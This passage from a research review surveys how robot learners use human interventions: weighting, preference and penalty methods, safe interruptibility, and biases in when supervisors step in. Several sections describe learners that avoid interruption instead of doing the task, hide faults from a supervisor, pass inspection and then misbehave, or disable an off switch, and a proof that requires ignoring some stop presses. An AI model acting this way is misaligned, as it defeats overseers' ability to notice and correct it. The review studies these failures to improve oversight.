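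- Φ turns the result into a probability. It is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below the number in brackets, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(−1) is 16%.

Suppose the robot is on tile 5, where backing out is worth 2 and entering tile 6 is worth −2. The supervisor would back out. If they think there is a three-in-four chance that the robot will enter tile 6, then E is 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 2 = −1, which is 3 less than the value of backing out. If the controls are within reach and c is 1, the probability of stepping in is Φ(2). If the supervisor has to cross the room and c is 4, the probability falls to Φ(−1).

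| The supervisor's estimate of the chance that the robot will enter tile 6 | Low effort (c = 1) | High effort (c = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 98% | 16% |
| 25% | 50% | 0.1% |

The same silence can therefore mean very different things. If tile 6 is this bad, a supervisor who expects trouble and can easily step in stays silent only 2% of the time, so silence is good evidence that the tile isn't this bad. When stepping in is hard, they stay silent 84% of the time even if the tile is this bad, and the robot learns very little. A supervisor may also stay silent because they trust the robot too much, and the log then looks the same as if they had approved.

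Korkmaz and Bıyık get the overall probability in a state by averaging the formula over all the actions the supervisor might take. They model a noisy supervisor as Jeon and colleagues do, but with β set to 1 and action values in place of rewards. The supervisor in our example would then back out 98% of the time, so averaging barely changes the first row of the table.

Under this assumption, the robot also doesn't have to know the values. If the supervisor is 55 times as likely to back out as to enter tile 6, the difference in value is the natural logarithm of 55, or about 4. The robot can therefore replace every difference in value with a difference in log-probability under a policy. MILE trains one neural network as that policy and another as the supervisor's mental model. It adjusts both so that the formula predicts takeovers where they happened and none where they didn't. It also trains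 the policy to copy the corrective actions. If the formula predicts a takeover and the supervisor stays silent, training changes the networks so that the formula gives that silence a higher probability. After training, the robot uses only the policy.

In simulation, Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a Moon-landing game and three robot-arm tasks. After one round of training, it had the best results or tied for the best on all four. It tied with HG-DAgger and two methods that reweight the data on the landing game, and with RLIF, which penalises the learner for being interrupted, on inserting a peg. In a longer test on two of the arm tasks, with one run per round, MILE matched the simulated supervisor's success rate within ten rounds, and then exceeded it.

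These comparisons favoured MILE. The simulated supervisors used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in, and the other methods started without the demonstrations they normally use. When Korkmaz and Bıyık supplied some for one task, the methods based on imitation became competitive.

The tests with people are better evidence. When a real robot arm had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while the imitation-based methods barely improved. In a separate study, ten people supervised the arm on the same task and took control for 30% to 40% of the time. MILE predicted their takeovers more accurately than always guessing "no takeover", which would have been right 60% to 70% of the time, and more accurately than an ordinary neural network trained on the same people's earlier takeovers.

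MILE assumes that the supervisor predicts the robot correctly, and the study helped with this by showing each participant three runs beforehand. The designer also has to choose c, and Korkmaz and Bıyık set it separately for each task without measuring anyone's effort. Finally, they note that the formula looks only at the present state, whereas people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. (*Q-OIL*, a paper from 2026, reports that takeovers tend to follow a stall in progress.)

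### Changing how much each sample counts

A simpler approach keeps behaviour cloning and changes the weight of each sample. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Intervention Weighted Regression, which copies both the learner's and the supervisor's actions but draws half of every training batch from each. If the supervisor was in control for 10% of the steps, each of those steps counts nine times as much as one of the learner's. The method assumes that people take over at *bottlenecks*, the parts of a task that need precision, and that whatever they leave alone is worth repeating.

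Three people used the system to teach a simulated arm to load a coffee machine. Average success rose from 52% to 88% with IWR and to 70% with HG-DAgger. When Mandlekar and colleagues trained IWR on the data collected with HG-DAgger, it reached 86%, so most of its advantage over HG-DAgger came from using the stretches when nobody intervened, not from better corrections.

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, which also treats the run-up to each takeover separately. The operator took about two seconds, or 15 robot actions, to react, so Sirius gives the 15 steps before a takeover a weight of zero. It raises the share of interventions to half of the training data, leaves the share of demonstrations unchanged and fills the rest with the learner's other steps. If the data are 10% demonstrations, 10% interventions, 5% run-up and 75% other learner steps,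 the target shares are 10%, 50%, 0% and 40%, so each intervention step gets a weight of 5 and each of the other learner steps gets 0.53.

Liu and colleagues report that Sirius's success rates were 8% higher than IWR's in simulation and 27% higher on real robots. Each task had only one operator, and a slower operator would leave some mistakes outside the 15-step window, where Sirius would copy them as good behaviour. Inside the window, a weight of zero stops the robot from copying those steps but doesn't teach it to avoid them. EIL does teach avoidance, which matters if the mistake was entering a forbidden place.

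### Turning the run-up into preferences

EIL and Sirius both need a cut-off between acceptable steps and the steps leading up to a takeover. Another approach is to record *preferences*, which indicate only that one piece of behaviour was better than another. The simplest preference compares the correction with what the robot was going to do. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) extends each intervention to the states the robot was likely to reach next. It assumes that the supervisor always knows the best action and carries it out accurately.

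*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes PHIL, a method that keeps predicting what the robot would do while the operator is in control. The operator sees these predictions, but the robot doesn't carry them out. PHIL treats the predictions as candidates for rejection until the operator lets go, then treats the current prediction as accepted. An operator who sees a good prediction but finishes the movement anyway would create a false rejection.

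*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) also extracts preferences from the time before the takeover. It tests two assumptions about how the supervisor judged the robot's behaviour. Under the "decreasing" assumption, the behaviour looked worse at every step until the supervisor stepped in. Under "peak-and-drop", it looked better and better up to some point and then got worse, and the program has to estimate when the peak occurred.

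A neural network learns a value V for each moment from these preferences. The probability that the supervisor prefers moment A to moment B is Φ((V(A) − V(B)) / 0.1). If A has a value of 0.5 and B has 0.4, this is Φ(1), or 84%. The model allows for noise, so a few wrong preferences need not spoil the learned values.

The data came from 120 people who watched a robot arm put blocks into matching holes and could grab it at any time. Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 of their corrections to test whether the learned values could identify the goal and predict how soon the person would step in. In initial tests, values learned from the decreasing assumption predicted the time until takeover with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 for peak-and-drop and 1.18 for values learned by comparing the correction with the robot's plan step by step. The step-by-step comparison was the best single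 source for identifying the goal. Combining it with the decreasing assumption worked well on both tests, including with people whose corrections were not in the training data.

The combination also beat a version of MILE on both tests. But MILE learns a policy, and Wang and Fitzgerald had to rebuild it to learn values, so the result is weak evidence about which method would train a better robot. They have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

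How much the timing adds depends on what other information the robot has. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), an earlier analysis of corrections from the same 120 people, found that timing helped to identify the goal when the program had only the start of a correction, except when the analysis included the corrections that came latest. Once the program had the point where the person let go of the arm, timing added nothing, because people usually let go very close to the goal.

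A prohibition has no such endpoint. If the supervisor pulls the delivery robot back from tile 6, where they let go shows where the robot may be, but the moment they grabbed it is the better clue to where it may not be. The decreasing assumption is a crude way to use that clue, because it would rank tile 5 below the storeroom just because the robot reached tile 5 later, even if the supervisor had no objection until the robot turned towards tile 6. A robot using this assumption would also learn nothing from a run without a takeover, since there would be no takeover to count back from.

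## Training a system to avoid being interrupted

A designer can also treat each intervention as a penalty and use reinforcement learning to train a policy that incurs as few as possible. The designer doesn't need to write a reward for the task by hand, and the supervisor doesn't need to know the best action. But the policy with the fewest interruptions may not do the task or even follow the rules.

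### A penalty for each interruption

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the simplest version of this penalty. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. If the supervisor then controls the robot for a few steps, those steps also go into the training data with a reward of 0, as do any initial demonstrations.

Suppose the delivery robot rolls from the storeroom onto tile 5 and turns towards tile 6, and the supervisor takes over. The move towards tile 6 gets a reward of −1. If later rewards count for 10% less with each step, the move onto tile 5 is worth −0.9 for a robot that goes on to tile 6, but 0 for one that backs out. The learner can therefore learn that tile 5 is harmless in itself. The designer doesn't have to decide how many steps before the takeover were bad, as they do in Expert Intervention Learning.

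Luo and colleagues argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a learner that copies the driver will also brake late, while one that loses reward whenever the driver takes over will learn not to get that close. In principle, the second learner can drive better than the safety driver.

Training a learner to avoid being interrupted works only if supervisors are more likely to step in when the learner's action is bad. In most of the tests, the supervisor was a program with two parts, a policy that chose its actions and a separate judge that scored actions. The program stepped in 95% of the time when the judge scored the supervisor's action higher than the learner's by a set margin, and 5% of the time otherwise. In a control condition, it stepped in at random moments.

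The table shows results for the strongest and weakest supervisors on three simulated tasks. The pen scores are success rates, and the other scores are scaled so that a reference expert gets 100.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
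| | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF did far better than its weak supervisors. Intervening at random times removed most of this advantage on the pen and walking tasks, so the timing was informative there. But on the hopping task, RLIF scored 75 even with random interventions from a weak supervisor. One likely reason is that the penalties mostly fall on the learner's own actions, while demonstrations and the supervisor's actions get no penalty. Even badly timed penalties would then push the learner towards the recorded behaviour. Every method also began with 10 or 50 expert demonstrations, so the learner had more to learn from than the weak supervisor.

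The weak supervisors in this table were clumsy but had good judgement. When Luo and colleagues paired the supervisor that scored 20 at walking with a worse judge, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 67, and with a very poor judge it fell to 34. They also prove that RLIF's learner falls short of the best possible policy by no more than the supervisor or the judge does, whichever is better, plus a term that grows with the margin for stepping in. But they assume that the supervisor's own behaviour would never trigger an intervention, which is unlikely if the supervisor is very clumsy and the judge is strict.

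A person supervised two tests on a real robot arm. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, the arm practiced for six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and then fit a peg into a tight hole in 20 out of 20 trials. It unfolded a cloth in 19 out of 20 trials after seven rounds. These tests had no random control, so they do not show how much the person's timing contributed.

People may not time their interventions as the simulated supervisors did. *Q-OIL* reports that, in data from eight people, the learner's latest action was about equally good whether or not the person stepped in. Its method adds a bonus to the supervisor's actions during a takeover instead of penalizing the step before. It keeps the bonus out of the estimates for earlier steps, because otherwise the learner would learn to value the mistakes that led the supervisor to take over.

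### A smaller penalty over more steps

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) spreads the penalty over the three steps before an intervention, since the earlier steps may also have contributed to it. The penalty is 0.05 for the last step, 0.03 for the one before it and 0.018 for the one before that. Only the first two interventions in a run are penalized. Unlike RLIF, the method also has a task reward of 10 for success and −2 for failure. The robot starts with a fixed policy trained on 20 demonstrations and learns an adjustment to add to each of the policy's actions, partly by copying what the operator does during takeovers.

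On an easy peg-insertion task, the robot reached 100% success after 8 minutes of practice. Without the penalties, it reached 92% after 30 minutes, and the operator still had to keep stepping in. Without direct copying of the human actions, it reached 20%. The penalties helped a good deal, but the robot learned more from copying the human actions.

Penalties this small can't enforce a safety constraint. An intervention reduces the reward by at most 0.098, while the rewards for success and failure differ by 12. Ignoring discounting, a forbidden shortcut would more than make up for the penalty if it raised the chance of success by one percentage point. Iavorskaia and colleagues kept the penalties small so that they would not outweigh the reward for success. RLIF avoids this trade-off because it has no task reward, but its reward therefore gives the robot no direct incentive to do the task.

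### The policies that avoid interruption

Suppose that each morning the delivery robot can take the fast route, take the slow route or wait in the storeroom. The supervisor stops it whenever it tries to enter tile 6, so it gets a penalty only on the fast route. A robot that always takes the slow route gets a perfect score, but so does one that always waits or one that mixes the two.

We can draw the robot's choices among the three options as a triangle. Each corner stands for always choosing one option, and every other point for a mixture. The intervention rate is the share of mornings on which the robot takes the fast route. It is zero at every point on the edge between the "slow" and "wait" corners, so the penalty doesn't push the learner toward any one of them.

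Pronovost and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. They describe a policy by its *visit frequencies*, which measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. This list of numbers places the policy at a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. The points for all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape like a triangle or a cube, but usually with many more dimensions. The intervention rate is

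sum over all state-action pairs of (visit frequency × probability of an intervention)

This is a linear function, meaning a weighted sum of the coordinates. On a flat-sided shape, the points where a linear function is lowest always form a *face*, which may be a single corner, an edge or a larger flat side. If some policy can avoid interventions entirely, so does every policy on that face.

The face also excludes actions that the supervisor would never stop but that make a later stop unavoidable. Similarly, the constraints that Qadri and colleagues studied covered every state from which failure was inevitable.

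Pronovost and colleagues measure how *informative* a supervisor's interventions are by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on the face. The smaller the difference, the more informative the interventions. If a delivery is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, the difference on our edge is 1. If the supervisor also penalised the robot for waiting, only the "slow" corner would remain, so the difference would be 0 and all policies that avoided interventions would be equally good. But the designer needs to know the true reward to calculate this difference, and the method was supposed to work without it.

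A supervisor who interrupts every action except the best one narrows the face to a single point, while one who vetoes only forbidden actions usually leaves it large. Vetoes of the second kind are the clearest evidence of what is forbidden, but they are among the least informative by this measure.

Pronovost and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simulated spacecraft that had to land on the Moon. A program stopped the run whenever the spacecraft descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid these stops by keeping the spacecraft away from the ground, so it never landed.

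### Staying close to an earlier policy

To choose among the policies on the face, the learner needs some other information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues get it from a *prior policy*, one that the learner already has before the interventions begin. Theirs came from behaviour cloning on demonstrations. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), looks for the policy with the highest value of

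−(number of interventions) − ω × (departure from the prior policy)

The departure is the sum, over the steps of a run, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. As in RLIF, later steps count for less. The number ω is the weight given to the departure.

Suppose the prior policy takes the fast route on 60% of mornings, takes the slow route on 30% and waits on 10%. If ω is very small, RIFT drops the fast route and keeps the other two options in their original 3-to-1 ratio, so the robot takes the slow route on 75% of mornings and waits on 25%. If the robot always picks its most likely action after training, as in Pronovost and colleagues' tests, it will deliver the parcel every morning. RLIF's learning algorithm favours more varied behaviour when rewards are equal, so the robot would split its mornings evenly between the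 slow route and waiting.

A large ω would keep too much of the prior. If each intervention carries a penalty of 1, the robot would still take the fast route 36% of the time with ω at 1, and about 1% of the time with ω at 0.2. Pronovost and colleagues set ω to 0.001 for the lander and 0.01 for two simulated walking and running robots.

RIFT's ideal solution provably has a lower intervention rate than the prior policy, unless the prior's rate was already as low as possible. RLIF has no such guarantee, because its intervention rate can rise if the designer gives too much weight to variety. RIFT's guarantee covers only interventions, so it doesn't ensure that the robot does the task any better.

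In simulation, though, RIFT usually did improve at the task. On the lander, it beat its prior policies with strict, moderate and lax supervisors, while RLIF did well only when the supervisor was strict. Pronovost and colleagues then made the interventions less reliable:

| Interventions | RLIF's successful landings | RIFT's successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 62% | 99% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
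| 99% of the necessary stops missing | 20% | 95% |
| False alarms in 90% of good runs | 67% | 91% |
| False alarms in 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

False alarms hurt RIFT more than missed stops because each one ended the run, leaving the learner with no data on what would have come next. RIFT also worked when the supervisor stopped descents that an expert pilot would have made. It learned to approach more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

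Beyond the interventions themselves, RIFT can only use information that the prior policy contains. Pronovost and colleagues built one prior by training a policy on the intervention penalty alone. That prior landed nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly improved on it because it contained no information beyond the interventions. When the supervisor enforced only a rule about horizontal movement, RIFT usually landed, but when it failed, it crashed into the ground, which the rule didn't cover.

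The demonstrations give the robot a reason to deliver the parcel, and the vetoes rule out the route over tile 6. However, Pronovost and colleagues have tested RIFT only with programs as supervisors, not with people.

### Avoiding the fault or only the interruption

An intervention penalty depends on the supervisor's reaction, which a robot can change without correcting its fault. Suppose a cabinet hides part of the floor, and the robot can reach tile 6 from behind it without the supervisor noticing. A policy that does this gets no penalties, so it scores the same as the slow route. Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner learner similarly waited in a corner where the blocker failed to recognise the danger. In the simulations by Luo and colleagues and by Pronovost and colleagues, the learner could not hide a fault because the supervising programs could see everything it did.

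Removing the penalty does not necessarily solve this. In one test, Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty to zero but had the learning algorithm treat a stop as final. The lander still learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers explain that ending a run early acts as a penalty because the policy can't collect any more reward. In their main experiments, a stop also ended the run, but the algorithm counted an estimate of the reward the policy would have earned if the run had continued.

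*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this kind of accidental penalty. It assumes the designer has given the system the right reward for the task and doesn't want interruptions to change what it learns. In the paper's example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse or 1 for going out and carrying a box in. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going out then earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though carrying boxes is the more important job.

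Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if its policy approaches the one that would be best if no interruption ever happened again. They treat the interruption as an action that the supervisor imposes on the robot. Whether it distorts learning then depends on how the learner estimates the value of an action. Two common methods add the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next action, but they choose that next action differently:

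- *Q-learning* uses the best next action available, whatever the robot actually did. After going outside, the best action is to carry a box, so going outside is worth 1.
- *Sarsa* uses the next action that the robot actually carried out. Half the time this is the shutdown, so going outside is worth 0.5.

Unlike Q-learning, Sarsa is not safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa's updates use the action its own policy would have chosen, even if the supervisor overrode that action.

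The proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, including actions that the supervisor wants to block. The system therefore has to ignore some presses of the stop button, although the share it ignores shrinks towards zero. Under one schedule that the proof allows, the system would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. A designer could choose a much lower rate, but it can't be zero from the start. Ignoring a press may be acceptable if the button is meant to keep a robot out of the rain, but not if it is meant to stop a car from hitting a pedestrian.

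Langlois and Everitt's *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) extended the analysis to any case where the action carried out can differ from the one the policy chose. It compared four training methods. One, *virtual Sarsa*, makes the same change as Orseau and Armstrong's corrected Sarsa. Another, *evolution strategies*, tries out many policies and favours those with the highest total reward, without estimating the value of single actions.

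One of their tests gave the learner a reward with a flaw in it. The learner could do a task in reality or in a simulation, and in either place it could complete the task properly or exploit the flaw:

| | Complete the task | Exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| In reality | 2 | 3 |
| In the simulation | 0 | 1 |

If the learner chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor ended the real task and the learner received a penalty of 3. In a separate test, the learner could disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it from reaching its goal.

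| Training method | What it learned in the flawed task | Reward | Disabled the off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor stopped it | −3 | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | The same | −3 | No |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw | 1 | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Completed the task in the simulation but exploited the flaw in reality | 3 | Yes |

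None of the four methods learned to complete the real task properly. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa acted as if the supervisor could not override them, so they had no incentive to get around the supervision. Ordinary Sarsa accounted for future overrides, so it had an incentive to move to places without supervision. Evolution strategies also had an incentive to change how the policy looked to the supervisor, and they found the policy that passed inspection and then misbehaved. Langlois and Everitt argue that the lower-scoring methods may be preferable here, because the supervisor can see from their repeated failures that the reward is wrong.

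Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In another test, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made many of the learner's later actions random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, which ignore overrides, chose the whisky, while the methods that disabled the off switch avoided it. For the same reason, a robot that ignores its supervisor's overrides may fail to protect itself from damage that makes its actions unreliable.

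An interruption can also cause problems after it ends, regardless of the incentives during training. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulated drones whose policies kept a memory of recent events. A temporary override disturbed this memory, and the drones were more likely to collide after they regained control. A redesigned memory that gave the policy information about the interruption cut these collisions by 74%.

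RLIF would still give a system an incentive to avoid interruptions even if its learning method ignored overrides. Its algorithm estimates future value from the policy's own next action, much as virtual Sarsa does, so an override alone might have little effect on what the system learns. But RLIF also gives a reward of −1 for an interruption, so the algorithm reinforces any behaviour that avoids one.

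A learner that ignores interruptions completely has the opposite problem, because it can't learn a prohibition from them. If our robot used Q-learning with only a reward for fast deliveries, it would keep heading for tile 6, and the supervisor would have to stop it every morning. A designer could instead use the vetoes to train a separate blocker, as Saunders and colleagues did, and train the delivery policy with a method that ignores the blocker's overrides. The delivery policy would then have no incentive to get around the blocker, but it would depend on the blocker for as long as the robot was in use. (The off-switch game takes another approach, in which the robot has a reason to allow interruptions because it is unsure what the supervisor wants.)

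## When people step in, and the bias this creates

A veto is logged only if the learner attempts something forbidden and the supervisor notices, decides that it is worth stopping, and acts in time. Each of these conditions filters out some of the learner's mistakes, so the logged interventions are a biased sample. A learner that ignores this bias will treat whatever the supervisor missed as allowed.

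### Four filters

A supervisor can veto only what the learner attempts. If the delivery robot never strays towards tile 7, the log will contain nothing about tile 7. The bottlenecks that Mandlekar and colleagues described also make up a much larger share of the takeover data than of a normal run. As the policy improves, it makes mistakes in different places, so takeovers from the first week and the tenth reflect different policies.

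If the supervisor doesn't notice a violation, or notices but decides that stepping in isn't worth the effort, the log entry looks exactly like the entry for a permitted move. MILE accounts for this effort, but most methods don't. People probably let small violations go more readily than serious ones, so a learner that treats every lack of intervention as approval will tend to learn a laxer rule than the one the supervisor has in mind.

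When the supervisor acts late, the violation does appear in the data, but it is attached to the wrong step. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

These losses compound. Suppose the supervisor notices 80% of violations, thinks 90% of those are worth stopping, and reacts in time to 97% of the ones they try to stop. The supervisor then stops about 70% of all violations, so about three in ten go through, even though no single step lets through more than a fifth.

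The supervisor performs every action in a demonstration, so nobody has to notice a mistake or react to it. But demonstrations have a different bias because they show few errors or recoveries, especially if the designer throws away failed runs. Intervention data at least contain the mistakes that somebody caught.

Demonstrations may have an advantage over interventions when harms are hard to see. Suppose tile 7 is off limits because its surface is soft and wears down slightly under heavy objects. A supervisor who knows this will steer around tile 7 in every demonstration but may not notice when the robot crosses it. Only the demonstrations would then contain evidence of the rule, even if the robot can't tell the rule from a habit.

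### What sets off a takeover

*Q-OIL* (November 2026) tested some common assumptions about when people step in. Eight people with experience in remote robot control supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, producing 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference policy and a value function that estimates how soon the robot could finish from any state.

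In *Q-OIL*'s data, all eight participants tended to take over after a period in which the value had levelled off or fallen. Their takeovers depended more on progress over a longer stretch than on a bad action, which is the trigger that methods such as RLIF assume.

Their corrections were also worse than their demonstrations. Each action's score is the number of steps the robot would then need to finish, divided by the number it would need after the best action, so a perfect action scores 1. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. In 30% of takeovers, the person left the robot further from finishing than it was when they took over. Takeovers begin in awkward positions, which may account for part of the gap, but a method that treats corrections as expert actions will copy many poor ones.

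The researchers then built a simulated supervisor that reacts to progress:

progress = V(current state) − V(state k steps earlier)

V is the value function. The simulated supervisor steps in with one probability when progress is below a threshold, and with a lower one otherwise. The researchers chose k and the threshold to fit the human data. On held-out data, the model predicted 61% of the real interventions, but only 17.5% of its predictions were right. A model that reacts to single bad actions predicted 45% of the interventions and was right 11% of the time, while random guessing scored 8.4% on both measures. So stalled progress predicts interventions better than single bad actions do, but it is still a weak predictor of any particular intervention.

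The progress model was better at predicting which learning methods work with real people. Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success rate. When the progress model replaced the people, the six methods finished in the same order. The model that reacts to bad actions gave a different order and favoured HG-DAgger. RLIF, which had done so well with simulated supervisors of that kind, failed to learn the tasks from real people in the time available. The test was small, and two of the six methods were versions of the researchers' own, but the results are a reason to doubt rankings that come only from simulated supervisors.

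The Q-OIL learning algorithm gives little weight to copying the corrections, and its bonus for the supervisor's actions matters less as takeovers become rarer. On three tasks with a real robot arm, its success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of other methods, and it needed nearly 30% less human effort.

If people generally step in when a robot stalls, they are likely to miss violations of safety constraints, because our robot makes excellent progress while it crosses tile 6. The experiment can't settle whether this happens, since its tasks involved picking up and placing objects, with no forbidden region to enter. The participants were also there to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may partly explain why they responded to stalls.

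### A good robot and a bad one

People also change their standards to suit the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to watch a robot arm put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes and to grab the arm whenever they saw fit. The arm was on course to succeed in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half.

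People missed 2.8% of the good robot's failures and 11.3% of the bad one's, though Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust the good robot too much and miss its failures. People also needlessly corrected the good robot in 9.8% of the trials that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the bad one. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

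From these rates we can work out what silence meant in each case. The counts are averages per participant.

| | Good robot | Bad robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trials heading for failure | 16 | 48 |
| Failures nobody corrected | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Trials heading for success | 48 | 16 |
| Successes nobody corrected | 43.3 | 15.7 |
| Share of uncorrected trials that failed | 1% | 26% |

Most of the difference comes from the robots themselves. If people had also missed 11.3% of the good robot's failures, the share would still have been only 4%. Wang and colleagues also report this share directly, as 7.1% for the good robot and 4.1% for the bad one, and they advise designers to trust silence less when a robot is highly competent. These figures don't fit the miss rates behind the table, which put the robots in the opposite order, so it's unclear from the study whether people's silence is better evidence with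 the good robot or the bad one.

Wang and colleagues later analysed the timing of 3,585 corrections and found that many participants waited until the arm had almost finished its movement. Corrections from the early part of the movement made up only 6.5% of the data, too few to analyse separately. A model that used seven features of the arm's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the right hole, predicted takeovers better than one that made the usual assumption that only the efficiency of the arm's path matters.

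Timing helped with early guesses at the goal but hardly improved estimates of the task's "constraints", the paper's term for the exact positions from which the shape would drop in. Wang and colleagues think the task may have been too simple for timing to improve those estimates. These constraints are not prohibitions, so whether timing would help locate a forbidden place remains open.

### Slow reactions

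Even an attentive supervisor needs time to act. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews research on drivers taking over from automated cars. Across 520 cases in the literature, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to make their first deliberate input after the car signaled them to take over. Study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases reported by manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

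A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 82 metres in 2.72 seconds. Some drivers are much slower than average, and these times are all measured from the car's request. A supervisor who gets no alarm has to spot the problem first.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much worse a robot learns when its supervisor steps in late. They trained HG-DAgger on three equally large sets of corrections for a simulated humanoid robot. The supervisor was a program that stepped in once the robot's recent errors added up to a set limit, so a higher limit meant a later takeover. The trained robots earned an average reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. Late corrections show how to escape serious trouble, but in this experiment that did not make up for the missing examples of how to avoid it.

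In the same work, people supervising simulated cars stepped in late without being asked to. Sometimes they didn't react in time, and sometimes they saw the car slowly going wrong and waited to see whether it would recover.

### Fading attention and growing trust

People are bad at watching for rare events. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people monitor the road for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car. Participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and reacted more slowly. They also found the monitoring demanding and stressful.

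Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have studied it since the 1940s, beginning with radar operators. *Underload on the Road* explains that most of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes, and that it is more likely when the task is undemanding and the events are rare. As a learner improves, supervising it becomes less demanding and its mistakes become rarer, so the supervisor becomes less likely to notice the ones that remain.

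Trust also grows over weeks. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the American road-safety institute IIHS, describes volunteers who drove a Volvo that could steer and control its speed under supervision. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, also from IIHS, describes a later trial in which one group of drivers was distracted for more than 30% of the time they used such a system.

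*Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which needs constant supervision. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes with usable data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. In 82% of 135 incidents, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These figures leave out hazards that drivers handled in time, so they don't measure the share of hazards drivers catch.

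NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by US accident investigators, describes two Fords that hit stationary vehicles at over 70 miles per hour. Neither driver braked or steered, though in both cases a car just ahead had swerved around the same obstacle. The investigators found that one driver had relied too much on the automation and that the other, who was also impaired and speeding, probably had too.

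These drivers behaved quite differently from the people who watched the good robot arm so closely. But that arm was heading for failure in one trial out of four, the session lasted about an hour, and participants expected extra pay for each success. A car may go for weeks without needing help. Someone supervising a delivery robot that works well day after day will probably monitor it more like the drivers monitored their cars.

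### The arithmetic of silence

We can calculate how strongly the absence of an intervention indicates that an action was permitted. Suppose a learner takes 10,000 actions and 2% of them break a constraint. The supervisor catches 70% of the violations and also stops 1% of the permitted actions by mistake.

| | Violations | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 9,800 |
| Stopped | 140 | 98 |
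| Unchallenged | 60 | 9,702 |

Of the 9,762 unchallenged actions, 60 are violations, or 0.6%. If the supervisor catches only 20%, 160 violations go through and the share is 1.6%. In general,

share of silence that hides a violation = v(1 − c) / [v(1 − c) + (1 − v)(1 − f)]

where v is the share of actions that are violations, c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Without any supervisor, the share would be 2%. The inattentive supervisor's silence is therefore hardly better evidence than no supervision at all, yet 98.4% of the unchallenged actions are permitted, which sounds reassuring. That figure mostly reflects how rarely the learner breaks the rule.

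A veto is also weaker evidence of a violation when the catch rate is lower. With a 70% catch rate, 59% of the stopped actions are real violations, compared with only 29% with a 20% catch rate.

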